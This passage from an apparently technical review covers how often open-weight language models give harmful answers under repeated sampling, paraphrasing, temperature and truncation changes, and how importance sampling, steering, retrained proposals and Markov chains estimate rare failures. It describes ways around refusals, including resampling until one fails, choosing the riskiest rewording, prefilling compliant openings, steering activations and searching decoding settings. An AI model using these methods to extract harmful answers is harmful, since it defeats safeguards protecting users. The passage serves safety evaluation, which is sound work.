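The number of samples also affects which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie under greedy decoding. With 100 answers per request, on a subset of 100 requests, Llama gave a harmful answer to 11 percent of requests and Qwen to 17 percent. Llama did worse with 10,000 answers, and Angell and colleagues report that the order changes after about 1,000. Apparently, Qwen has more requests with a harm rate of around one in a hundred, while Llama has more with rates between that and one in ten thousand. Llama could therefore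 be a reasonable choice for a small internal tool, and Qwen for a service with millions of users.

The table compares different decoding methods as well as different numbers of answers. Greedy decoding can refuse a request every time even if 40 percent of randomly sampled answers to it would be harmful. A single random sample at the same settings would be a better baseline. The figures for 100 answers also come from random sampling, and for Llama-3.1-8B, going from 100 answers to 10,000 raised the share of requests with at least one harmful answer from 11 to 74 percent. The two sets of requests differ, but the gap is too large for greedy decoding to be the main explanation.

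Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answer to 82 percent of the requests in 10,000 attempts at each. For any one of these requests, the true harm rate could still be as high as 0.03 percent (three divided by 10,000) at 95 percent confidence, or 300 harmful answers in a million.

Rewording a request can matter as much as repeating it. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the models being tested. They sampled 100 answers to the paraphrase with the highest estimated risk. The share of requests with a harmful answer rose from 11 to 61 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17 to 64 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5 to 31 percent for Phi-4. Picking the riskiest of 25 paraphrases exaggerates what a typical user would see, but a low rate of harmful answers for one wording is weak evidence that the rate will be low for another.

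### How much of this could be judge error

Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, independently each time, the chance that a request gets at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

so the judge alone would mark 63 percent of requests as harmful. That is about the figure for Qwen2.5-7B. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges are fallible and could be a source of error in their estimates, but they give no error rate.

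The reported results limit how large a uniform error rate can be. If the judge were wrong about every Olmo-3-7B answer it flagged as harmful, its error rate f would satisfy 1 − (1 − f)^10,000 = 0.179, which gives f ≈ 0.00002, or two in 100,000. At the same rate, false flags would account for at most 17.9 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's requests, and about 68 percent would still have a harmful answer. For Phi-4, the figure would be only about 11 percent.

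But the judge may be less accurate on some models than on others. For errors alone to produce Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percent, the judge would have to wrongly flag about 13 answers in 100,000, roughly seven times the limit for Olmo. This is possible if Llama words its refusals in a way the judge tends to misread. However, with the same error rate on every request, only 1.3 percent of requests would have been flagged after 100 answers, and the observed figure was 11 percent. Some requests must therefore be flagged far more often than others, either because Llama answers them or because the judge makes more mistakes on their subject.

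*SARSteer* (2025) tested models that take audio input and used a different judge, which made this kind of mistake. When people checked 500 of its labels, they found that it had labeled 43 safe answers as unsafe and only three unsafe answers as safe. All 43 began with a clear refusal and went on to harmless remarks about the topic, such as why the request was dangerous. A model that tends to explain its refusals would be wrongly flagged more often than one that simply declines.

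High overall agreement between judges can hide this problem. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) looked for failures that were absent from a model's first five answers but appeared by the twenty-fifth. Its two criteria for harm agreed on 98.8 percent of one set of answers from a Qwen model, but nearly all of those answers were obviously harmless. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.387. If both criteria flagged equally many answers, these figures imply that each flagged about 1 percent, and that only about a quarter of the answers flagged by either were flagged by both.

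The best evidence on the StrongREJECT judge's reliability comes from *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025). Two people graded 400 answers that the judge had scored at 0.5 or above. Some came from greedy decoding, and the rest from runs in which only one sampled answer had a high score, since these seemed most likely to be false positives. Correcting the judge's errors lowered the measured success rates considerably in some settings, but repeated sampling still found more harm than greedy decoding. Most successful runs contained several harmful answers, so their success didn't depend on a single score.

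Those experiments used attacks, which make harmful answers more common. For plain requests with harm rates near one in 10,000, a single flagged answer often decides the result. Someone could check this quickly by reading one flagged answer for each of the roughly 230 requests that Llama-3.1-8B failed. Until then, the result for Llama seems mostly sound, but a large share of the flags behind the lower figures for Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B could be false.

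### Sixteen, 64 and 1,024 answers

Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern with fewer sampled answers. They took 100 harmful requests from each of four benchmarks and sampled at temperature 1 without top-p truncation. The table shows their results averaged over the four benchmarks.

| Model | At least one harmful answer in 16 | In 64 | In 1,024 |
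|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21% | 43% | 88% |
| Llama-2-13B | 48% | 77% | nearly 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 87% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45% | 74% | 99% |

Larger models in the Qwen3 family resist repeated sampling somewhat better, but they still produce harmful answers. On AdvBench, one of the four benchmarks, the larger Qwen3-32B gave a harmful answer to 15 percent of requests within 64 tries and to 56 percent within 1,024. When the researchers ended each request with a few words that typically open a helpful reply, the figure for 64 tries rose to 99 percent. This suggests that harmful answers are rare largely because the model seldom begins them, and that it continues fairly easily once it has started to comply. The evidence is indirect because the added words were part of the request, not the answer.

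Repeating a request also compared well with deliberate attacks. Hajra and colleagues tried five methods that search for a prompt to break Qwen2.5-7B's refusals on AdvBench. The best method succeeded on 48 percent of requests, while sampling 16 answers to each original request succeeded on 49 percent. The comparison put the attacks at a disadvantage because it counted only one answer per attack prompt, and the attacks succeeded more often with more samples.

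Harmful answers found by sampling can be used to train a model to fail less often. When Hajra and colleagues trained a model to avoid harmful answers they had collected by plain sampling, the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 64 tries fell from 75 to 36 percent. Training on a more varied collection reduced it to 24 percent.

These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Angell and colleagues. Both groups sampled Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 1, but one got harmful answers to 87 percent of requests within 64 tries, while the other got them to 17 percent within 100 tries and 64 percent within 10,000. The requests differ, the criteria for harm may differ too, and Angell and colleagues do not mention a truncation setting when describing their repeated sampling. The same model can therefore look much safer in one study than in another. The rise in harmful answers with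 more samples is much better established than any particular percentage.

### Whether truncated sampling removes the harmful answers

A sampler that keeps only the 40 likeliest tokens at each step can never produce an answer that requires a token outside that set, so truncated sampling could remove some of these harmful answers.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found many harmful answers even when sampling kept only the likeliest tokens. They ran Llama 2-7B in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, with k = 40, p = 0.9 and a temperature of 0.8. When they sampled one answer to each of 50 AdvBench requests, none of their three judging methods flagged any as harmful. They then sampled 100 answers to each request.

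| How the answers were judged | Requests with at least one success in 100 |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's criteria | 50% |
| Informal reading by a researcher | about 42% |

The first method overcounts successes because it includes any text without a refusal phrase, even if the text is incoherent. The researcher who read the answers relied on personal judgment, but largely agreed with the Qwen3 judge on the cases it had marked as successes. The true figure is therefore probably near 40 or 50 percent. Hajra and colleagues found harmful answers to 18 percent of AdvBench requests after 64 samples from the same model, without top-p truncation and at a higher temperature. The studies differ in too many ways to show that truncation made harmful answers more common, but it didn't prevent them.

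Every token in these answers was among the 40 most likely at its step, after Ollama's mild penalty on repeated words. The harmful answers were therefore rare completions made of fairly likely tokens. A top-k list contains those tokens but doesn't show which ones lead to a harmful answer.

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, using a smaller k for the Qwen models and looser truncation for the Gemma models. They collected the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding, sampled ten answers to each, and counted the prompts with at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal. They tested three temperatures, keeping each model's truncation settings the same.

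| Model | Truncation | Temperature 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | k = 20, p = 0.8 | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | k = 20, p = 0.8 | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | k = 20, p = 0.95 | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | k = 64, p = 0.95 | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | k = 64, p = 0.95 | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | k = 64, p = 0.95 | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
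| Llama-3.1-8B | cutoff adapts to each step | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

These rates count all non-refusals, whether or not the answers were harmful. About half of the full set of test prompts were harmless, and some of the answers will be reasonable replies to questions that the model had refused by mistake. Howard and colleagues had three judge models vote on each answer and checked the votes against people's labels for 50 answers. People agreed with the judges on all 25 answers judged to be non-refusals, so the judges probably didn't mislabel many refusals as non-refusals.

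The failures were concentrated on certain prompts. At temperature 1.0, about 5.5 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's individual answers were not coherent refusals. If every prompt had this rate, 43 percent of prompts would have had at least one such answer in ten tries, but only 17 percent did. Putting the average failure rate into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N therefore overstates how many prompts fail within N tries.

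### What temperature changes

Temperature controls how random sampling is. The sampler divides every logit by a number T before applying softmax, which changes the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens u and v to

( P(v) / P(u) )^(1/T)

Suppose a compliant opening is a ten-thousandth as likely as the refusal at temperature 1. At temperature 2 it becomes a hundredth as likely, because doubling the temperature takes the square root of the ratio. At temperature 0.8 it falls to a hundred-thousandth.

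Dividing the logits by the temperature T never changes the order of the tokens, so top-k keeps the same ones at any temperature. Raising the temperature can make a harmful opening inside the top k much more common, but one outside it stays impossible. With top-p, a higher temperature can also let in more tokens if the software applies the temperature before the cutoff.

Truncation makes high temperatures more usable. With its default top-p of 0.9, Llama-3.1-8B produced degenerate text in 70.5 percent of answers at T = 1.5 and in nearly all at T = 2.0, so Howard and colleagues gave it a different truncation rule. With the new rule its text stayed coherent, including the answers in which it failed to refuse, so truncation can remove nonsense and still leave readable harmful answers.

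Other studies link higher temperature to more harmful answers, but their results on truncation differ. *SafeChain* (2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. The safety score of one of them, R1-7B, fell from 30 percent to below 20 as the temperature rose to 1.2, while changing p or k made no significant difference. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that raising temperature, p or k tended to increase harmful answers. Temperature had the strongest effect, particularly above 0.8 on a benchmark of difficult prompts. Hajra and colleagues also found that harm rose steadily with p when they sampled 64 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. Truncation would have a mild effect if most harmful answers consist of fairly likely tokens and a minority depend on unlikely ones.

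Yangsibo Huang and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that searching over decoding settings was enough to make models respond harmfully, as Angell and colleagues note.

A strict cut protects against answers that need an excluded token. An operator who fixes k = 20 can safely use a tool that ignores everything below rank 20, if the tool ranks tokens the same way the sampler does. The protection ends if the operator raises k or lets customers choose their own settings. Anyone who downloads the weights can also turn truncation off, and every model in these sampling studies has public weights.

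Nobody has reported how many of the harmful answers that Angell and colleagues found depend on tokens that top-k sampling would exclude. Repeating the experiment at several values of k, with the same temperature and judge, would show how many requests stop producing harmful answers. Checking the ranks of the tokens in the existing answers would take less computation but be less informative, because a long answer can contain an unlikely word unrelated to the harm.

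### Reading refusals inside the model

The repeated-sampling counts come from the models' finished answers, so they don't show whether an interpretability tool would have missed the harmful ones. Howard and colleagues did look inside the models, but they were studying how refusals form.

They trained a simple probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the greedy answer would be a refusal. On all seven models, it ranked a refused prompt above an answered one more than 99 percent of the time. In Qwen2.5-7B, the logit lens showed "sorry" as the top prediction from the 22nd or 23rd of the model's 28 layers. Of that model's 91 greedy refusals of harmful requests in one benchmark, 87 began "I'm sorry, but I".

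With random sampling at T = 2, 43 percent of the answers to refused prompts differed from the greedy opening within the first four tokens. About half of those matched no known refusal opening, and the rest refused in different words.

The probe's accuracy measures how well it predicts the model's most likely answer. A request that gets a harmful answer once in a hundred tries and one that gets it once in a billion would both be labeled "refused", so the labels did not train the probe to tell them apart. The two requests would also look alike through a lens that shows only "sorry".

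The requests in the StrongREJECT experiment would make a good test of such tools because their approximate harm rates are already known. For each model, a researcher could check the flagged answers by hand, then divide the refused requests into those that produced harmful answers in 10,000 tries and those that did not. The researcher could then test whether a lens or probe can tell the two groups apart before the model writes anything, and whether the tool does worse when it keeps only the most likely tokens.

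## Benchmarks of estimators: rare answers to a fixed prompt

Repeated sampling is impractical when harmful answers are very rare. Importance sampling needs far fewer answers because it draws them from a model that misbehaves more often. But it needs an accurate probability for every answer it counts, and those answers tend to contain tokens that are unlikely under the model being tested.

### The reweighting formula

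Let p(x) be the probability that the target model, the one being tested, gives answer x to a fixed prompt. Let q(x) be the probability of the same answer under the proposal, and let h(x) be 1 if a judge labels the answer harmful and 0 if not. The probability of a harmful answer is

μ = Σ p(x) × h(x)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

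μ = Σ q(x) × ( p(x) / q(x) ) × h(x)

This is now an average over answers drawn from the proposal. A researcher can therefore draw n answers from q and compute

estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × h(xᵢ), with w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

A harmful answer that is a thousand times as common under the proposal counts as a thousandth of an answer.

Suppose that μ is 0.0001 and the researcher can afford 500 answers. Plain sampling finds nothing harmful with probability

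(1 − 0.0001)^500 ≈ 0.95

In the other 5 percent of runs, it finds at least one harmful answer, so the estimate is at least 1/500, or twenty times the true value. The estimates average to the true value, but no single run can come close to it.

Now suppose that the target opens a harmful answer with "Sure" once in 10,000 tries, that the proposal does so once in five, and that both continue in the same way. Every harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. About 100 of the 500 answers are harmful, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001. Only the number of harmful answers varies from run to run, so the relative error is

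√( (1 − 0.2) / (0.2 × 500) ) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percent. Plain sampling would need 1.25 million answers to be as precise.

Real weights are not equal. An answer's weight is the product of the ratios between the two models' probabilities for each of its tokens, so small differences add up. If the ratio is 1.05 at every one of 100 tokens, the weight is about 131. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error:

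(relative error)² = (1/n) × ( (1 − r)/r + D/r )

Here r is the share of the proposal's answers that are harmful, and D is the variance of the weights among harmful answers divided by the square of their average weight. In the example, r is 0.2 and D is zero. If D were 4, the error would rise from 9 to 22 percent with the same number of harmful answers. A good proposal therefore must make harmful answers common while keeping their relative frequencies close to what they are under the target.

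### Why a truncated proposal gives too low an estimate

The derivation divides by q(x), so it works only if q(x) is above zero for every harmful answer the target can give. This is the support condition. Top-k truncation breaks it whenever the proposal drops a token the target may sample. The proposal can then never draw an answer containing that token, so taking more samples won't help.

Truncation can remove far more harmful answers than the ones that depend on an unusual token. The simplest proposal is the target model itself with top-k truncation. If the tail holds 3.3 percent of the probability at each step, as in the dough example, only about one in 800 of the untruncated model's 200-token answers contains no tail tokens. If harmful answers avoid the tail equally rarely, the estimate will be about 800 times too low, even if the missing tokens have nothing to do with the harm.

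Truncated models can still give harmful answers with different wording, but importance sampling weights each exact wording by its probability under the target. In this example, renormalization makes each surviving answer about 800 times likelier, so each gets a weight of about 1/800. Top-k truncation is harmless in many ordinary uses of a model, but it makes the estimate here badly wrong.

The average weight over all answers, harmful or not, is a partial check on whether the proposal can produce every answer the target can. If it can, the average should be close to one. In this example it would be 1/800. The check is less reliable with a steered proposal because the weights vary much more.

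If the deployed system samples with k = 50, the truncated distribution is the right target, and the proposal needs to cover only the tokens the deployed system keeps. These may not be the 50 likeliest tokens under the proposal, so using k = 50 for both models can leave some of them out. Sampling from the proposal's full distribution is safer. Any answer the target can't produce then gets a weight of zero, which wastes a sample but introduces no bias.

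Truncated records can cause the same error through the numerator. The weight requires the target's probability for every sampled token, and the proposal deliberately draws tokens that the target rarely uses. If a record holds a placeholder such as OpenAI's −9999.0 instead of the true log probability, and the researcher doesn't notice, the computed weight is zero and the estimate leaves out the rare answers the method was meant to find.

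### An unbiased estimate that is nearly always wrong

An estimator that meets the support condition is unbiased but can still be unreliable. Suppose again that μ is 0.0001 and harmful answers come in two kinds. Under the target, the first kind has a total probability of 0.00001 and the second has 0.00009. The proposal produces answers of the first kind 20 percent of the time and answers of the second kind once in a million.

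| | Probability under target | Probability under proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 0.00001 | 0.2 | 0.00005 |
| Second kind | 0.00009 | 0.000001 | 90 |

With 500 samples, only about one run in 2,000 includes an answer of the second kind. The estimate from that run is 90/500, or 0.18, which is 1,800 times too high. The estimate from every other run is about 0.00001, a tenth of the true value. The average estimate over all runs equals the true value.

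A typical run doesn't reveal the problem. It contains about 100 harmful answers, all with the same weight, and the usual formula gives a relative error of only 9 percent. Repeating the run ten times would almost certainly give the same wrong estimate each time. The average weight doesn't reveal the problem either, because the missing answers make up only 0.009 percent of the target's probability.

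Importance sampling is better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. An unbiased estimate that can't be negative has at most a 10 percent chance of being ten or more times too high, since otherwise its average would exceed the true value. There is no similar limit on underestimates. If the estimate is 1 percent, the true probability is unlikely to be below 0.1 percent, but if it is one in a billion, the proposal may have missed the ways the model usually fails.

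### Steering the target model

Angell and colleagues build their proposal distribution by steering the target model, which means changing its internal activations as it generates text so that it refuses less often. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but they are less like the target's own harmful answers, which makes the importance weights more uneven.

They use two adjustments to keep the proposal close to the target. The first mixes the two next-token distributions at every step:

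q(mixed) = (1 − α) × q(steered) + α × p

The mixed probability of a token is never less than α times its probability under the target, so the support condition holds for any α above zero, provided that p is the distribution the target samples from. The ratio for each token can't exceed 1/α. These ratios multiply, so even with α = 0.9, the limit on the weight of a 100-token answer is about 38,000. Choosing one of the two models at random before each answer, and sampling the whole answer from it, would limit the answer's weight to 1/α.

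The second adjustment uses the steered model for only the first few tokens and the target for the rest. After the switch, the two probabilities are equal and cancel out of the weight. This suits a model that rarely begins a harmful answer but readily continues one. The researchers choose the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point on 10 percent of the requests, then use the same proposal for every request. That proposal could therefore be poorly suited to a request with an unusual kind of harmful answer.

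On the StrongREJECT requests, the estimates generally matched those from 10,000 plain samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked on harmless questions that invite flattery or invented facts. Its advantage was largest for flattery, which was rarer.

These comparisons can't confirm estimates of much smaller probabilities, because 10,000 samples are a crude reference. Angell and colleagues also left out requests with no harmful answers in the reference sample, which makes the remaining reference values too high on average. If the true probability is one in 100,000, about 10 percent of reference samples of 10,000 answers contain a harmful one, and each of those samples gives a value at least ten times too high.

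The judge adds another source of error. In the example with "Sure", the proposal refuses 80 percent of the time and the target almost always, so each refusal has a weight of about 1.25. If the judge wrongly labels one of the 400 refusals harmful, this adds 1.25/500, or 0.0025, to an estimate that should be 0.0001. One mislabeled refusal outweighs all 100 correctly labeled harmful answers, so someone should read the flagged answers with the largest weights before trusting the result.

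### Rewordings and unseen requests

The estimator that needs less compute let Angell and colleagues find the riskiest of each request's 25 rewordings. Rewording often changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. Rewording one request about spreading xenophobia raised the estimate from about one in a million to 19 percent for Phi-4, and from 0.02 percent to 45 percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

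The high estimates are more trustworthy than the low ones. The researchers drew 200 plain samples for each of the riskiest rewordings, and the results agreed with the estimates. No comparable check is possible for a probability of one in a million. For another request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero. Softmax gives every answer some probability, so the zero reflects the sample rather than the model's true probability. Some of the enormous jumps may be partly due to the proposal missing the harmful answers to the original wording.

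Estimates for many requests can also help predict the worst risk among new ones. Let F(τ) be the share of evaluated requests with a harm probability of at most τ. If the new requests come from the same source and are independent, the chance that at least one of n requests exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

For example, if 1 percent of evaluated requests have a harm probability above 0.1, the chance that at least one of 100 new requests does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

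Angell and colleagues randomly assigned 30 percent of their 7,725 rewordings to an evaluation set and used it to predict the worst risks among the other 70 percent. The predictions were accurate, but the test was probably easy. If the split was by individual rewording, nearly every request in the larger set also appeared in the evaluation set in different words. The same estimator was also used for both sets, so any kind of harmful answer it missed would be missing from both the prediction and the result.

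### Iterative Unalignment

To test an estimator at one in a billion, a researcher needs events whose true probabilities are known. Yang and colleagues solve this by using artificial events. Most of their 319 events consist of one particular token appearing somewhere in a short continuation. They estimate the true probability by letting the model write normally and adding up, at each step, the probability it gives the token:

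Σ P(token given the text so far), up to the token's first appearance

If the token has a probability of one in ten billion at each of ten steps, a single continuation gives an estimate of one in a billion, even though the token never appears in it. With about a million continuations, the relative errors for the rarest events were 0.74 percent on GPT-2 Small and 1.32 percent on Gemma-2. Counting appearances would take about 100 billion continuations to get an estimate within 10 percent.

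This calculation needs complete next-token distributions. A top-50 list would almost never include a token this rare, so nearly every term in the sum would be zero.

Iterative Unalignment uses importance sampling, with a retrained copy of the target as the proposal. In each of 300 training steps, the copy generates 128 continuations and is trained to raise a score that stands in for the event. When the event is a single token, the score is that token's average log probability. To keep the copy close to the target, training penalizes the reverse KL divergence between their next-token distributions, computed over the whole vocabulary at every step. The software adjusts the penalty's strength during training according to how uneven the importance weights are.

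The variance of the weights is hard to estimate from a sample, although the formula for the relative error suggests penalizing it directly. As the example with two kinds of answers shows, the sampled weights can all be equal even when the proposal misses most of the event. In a toy model, Yang and colleagues found that most batches severely underestimated the variance because they contained no answers from the neglected region. Reverse KL is easier to estimate because it depends mainly on the answers the proposal produces. It discourages the copy from concentrating on a few convenient answers, but can't recover kinds of answers that the score misses.

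The benchmark measures error in powers of ten, as |log₁₀(estimate / true value)|, and reports the 95th percentile over repeated runs. A value of 1 means that 95 percent of estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. An estimate of zero has infinite error. The usual average of squared relative errors would be misleading because an estimate that is far too low has a squared relative error of at most 1, while one that is a hundred times too high has a squared relative error of 9,801.

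The table shows how many samples GPT-2 Small needed to reach an error of 1. The last column compares total computing time, including the time spent training the proposal. The rows for single tokens are geometric means over ten events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million.

| Event | Plain samples | Samples after training | Reduction in samples | Reduction in total computation |
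|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token within 10 | 87 million | 349 | 250,000 times | 1,750 times |
| One token within 30 | 77 million | 255 | 300,000 times | 1,660 times |
| One token within 50 | 92 million | 1,103 | 84,000 times | 949 times |
| "the", "was", "connect" in order | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 2,090 times | 35 times |
| "the", "was", "connect" in any order | 805,000 | 4,096 | 196 times | 11 times |
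| "the", "was", "and" in order | 1,156 | 96 | 12 times | none (59 times more) |

For one token within 50, this is the difference between about 37 minutes and 25 days on one processor. For events as common as the one in the last row, training the proposal takes far more computation than it saves. Stricter accuracy requirements reduced the savings in samples, but the saving in total computation for these rare single tokens stayed above 800-fold at every requirement shown.

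Events that can happen in several ways were harder to estimate. For example, the words "the", "was" and "connect" can appear in six orders, and the proposal has to cover them all. Harmful answers are likely to vary much more.

An error of 1 is also a loose standard for safety. The estimator that nearly always gives a tenth of the true value would score about 1 and roughly pass, and the 95th percentile is unaffected by its rare, enormous overestimates.

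The artificial events also favour the method because a token's own log probability is an almost ideal training score, and few real failures have anything comparable. An agent might delete important data through many different commands, for example. Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary condition as the score, such as issuing a delete command, even if many such commands are harmless. In a small preliminary test, they trained a proposal to produce one word and used it to estimate other events involving that word. The error grew as the events became less closely related to the training score.

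For single tokens, the best estimator is the sum used to find the true probabilities. Its reported precision implies that about a thousand ordinary continuations would estimate the probability of the rarest 50-token event to within roughly 24 percent, without training a proposal. Yang and colleagues did not let the methods they compared use this shortcut, because it isn't available for most failures. But a researcher who only wants to know how often a particular rare token appears should save the complete distributions and add up that token's probabilities.

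The largest model in these tests had about 2.6 billion parameters. Estimating single-token probabilities to within a factor of ten took 1,445 samples on this model, compared with 349 on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters. Nobody has yet compared Iterative Unalignment with the steered proposals of Angell and colleagues on the same events. Yang and colleagues excluded those proposals because building them requires examples of the rare behaviour. They tested simpler versions of their own method that steered activations or shifted logits, and these lost more of their advantage as the accuracy requirement became stricter.

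### Revising one answer at a time

A different approach from statistical physics needs no proposal model. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, build a chain of answers in which each one is a revision of the last. They give every answer a score s(x) and aim to draw answers from the tilted distribution

p(x) × e^(b × s(x)) / Z(b)

where b sets how strongly high scores are favoured and Z(b) makes the probabilities sum to one. At each step, the software cuts the current answer at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. It always accepts an ending that raises the score. If the score falls by d, it accepts the ending with probability e^(−b × d), and otherwise keeps the old answer. With b = 0.5, it would accept a drop of two points 37 percent of the time.

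Weighting each tilted answer by Z(b) × e^(−b × s(x)) corrects for the tilt, so that the weighted answers represent the original model. Nobody knows Z(b) in advance, so Dorman and colleagues combine answers from several values of b and estimate all the Z(b) values together. The result is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true value as the chains get longer, but it is biased because a finite chain still depends on where it started. The researchers discard the first tenth of the answers at each setting and all answers from any setting at which separate chains disagree too much.

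They tested the method on an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, looking for text that was unusually hard to read. With about 400 million generated tokens, they could estimate probabilities several orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could with the same number. Doubling the chain length changed some of the smallest estimates by nearly their full value, so those estimates are accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

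Some of the least readable text was nonsense, such as the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times. The model gave these answers a fairly high probability for their length. Once such a loop has begun, each repetition is likely. A top-k list would therefore include most of the tokens, but it would not show how rarely the model enters the loop.

The method needs only finished answers and a way to make the model continue from a partial one. Because it uses no token probabilities, truncated probability lists don't affect it, but truncated sampling would still change the distribution it measures.

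Refusals would be a hard case. In the published pseudocode, every cut keeps at least the first token of the answer, so a chain that starts with "Sorry" could never reach an answer that starts with "Sure". Allowing a cut before the first token would remove this barrier in principle. But if answers have 100 tokens and "Sure" has a probability of one in 10,000, only about one step in a million would make this change. The score also has to rise gradually towards the event. If a judge gives every refusal a zero, the scores don't show which refusals are closer to the event, and Dorman and colleagues say that such cases need a smoother substitute.

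Yang and colleagues compared this method with their own on five single-token events in GPT-2 Small, giving it 1.38 times as much computation.

| True probability | Iterative Unalignment | Markov chains |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

The chains never produced the token for the three rarest events, and Yang and colleagues warn that chains can fail this way while passing the usual convergence checks. The comparison is small, and the chains were not tuned for each event, so better settings might narrow the gap.

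### Black-box estimates

Steering and retraining require a model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial systems. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) requires only prompts and answers, but it varies the prompt, so it doesn't estimate the risk of rare answers to one fixed prompt.

The method reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the event was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. The longest tenth of answers to the first 1,000 random prompts had at least 878 tokens. The researchers made small changes to the prompts behind these answers, keeping only changes that still gave at least 878 tokens, until they had a new set of 1,000. The longest tenth of that set had at least 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth of the next had at least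 8,118. In the final set, 33.5 percent of answers reached 20,000, so the estimate was

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

This took 3,700 answers. Plain sampling with the same number would be expected to find just one.

The probability depends heavily on how the random prompts are made. Eshra and colleagues use the vocabulary of a second model to turn random numbers into strings of 40 tokens. For NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated chance of an overlong answer was 54.5 percent with the model's own vocabulary and 0.93 percent with a small Qwen model's. They say these figures are useful for comparing models on the same prompts but do not predict how often the behaviour will occur in use.

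In four comparisons with plain sampling, the averages over five runs fell within plain sampling's 95 percent confidence intervals. Eshra and colleagues did not validate much smaller probabilities, and they note that ties between answers can bias the results. Ties would be a serious problem for harmful answers, because if a judge scores every refusal as zero, there is no "most harmful tenth" to keep. The derivation also assumes that each prompt always gets the same answer. This held for the open models, which used greedy decoding, but the commercial models sampled at random, so a prompt could pass a threshold because of a single unusually long answer.

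### Extrapolating between two models

It is also possible to estimate a rare event without ever observing it in the target model. This takes a second version of the model with weakened refusals. At every step, software mixes the logits of the two versions:

z(mixed) = α × z(target) + (1 − α) × z(weakened)

With α = 0 the mixture is the weakened model, and with α = 1 it is the target. A researcher measures how often the mixture gives harmful answers at values of α where they are common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to α = 1.

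For a choice between two opening tokens, it is reasonable to expect a straight line because the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities is the difference between their logits, which changes linearly with α. If "Sure" is ten times as likely as "Sorry" in the weakened model and a ten-millionth as likely in the target, the ratio halfway between the two models is one in a thousand.

For whole answers, the line is not guaranteed to be straight, and a second harmful opening is enough to bend it. Suppose "First" can also begin a harmful answer and is four millionths as likely as "Sorry" in both versions, because weakening the refusals did not change this ratio. In the target, harmful openings then have a total probability of about 4.1 in a million, nearly all of it from "First". With 100 answers at each setting, however, the researcher would see harmful answers only up to about α = 0.4,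 and almost all of those would begin with "Sure". The points would fit a straight line well, but extending it to the target would give an estimate of one in ten million, which is 41 times too low.

Importance sampling with the weakened model as its proposal would have nearly the same error, because it would almost never draw an answer that begins with "First". The two methods could therefore give similar estimates that are both wrong. A model weakened in a different way might begin answers with "First" often enough to reveal the error.

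## Benchmarks of estimators: rare outputs across many inputs

Wu and Hilton built their benchmark for models that always output the likeliest token, so only the input is random. For an input drawn from a distribution D, and a target token t, the task is to estimate

P( z(t) > z(v) for every other token v )

where z(v) is the logit of token v at the end of the input. The answer depends on D as well as on the model. If an attacker finds the rare inputs and sends them deliberately, they are no longer rare.

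### The benchmark

Wu and Hilton used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They defined eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal strings, jumbled English words and scraps of Python code that end in a colon. The inputs were 21 to 34 tokens long, and each token was drawn independently.

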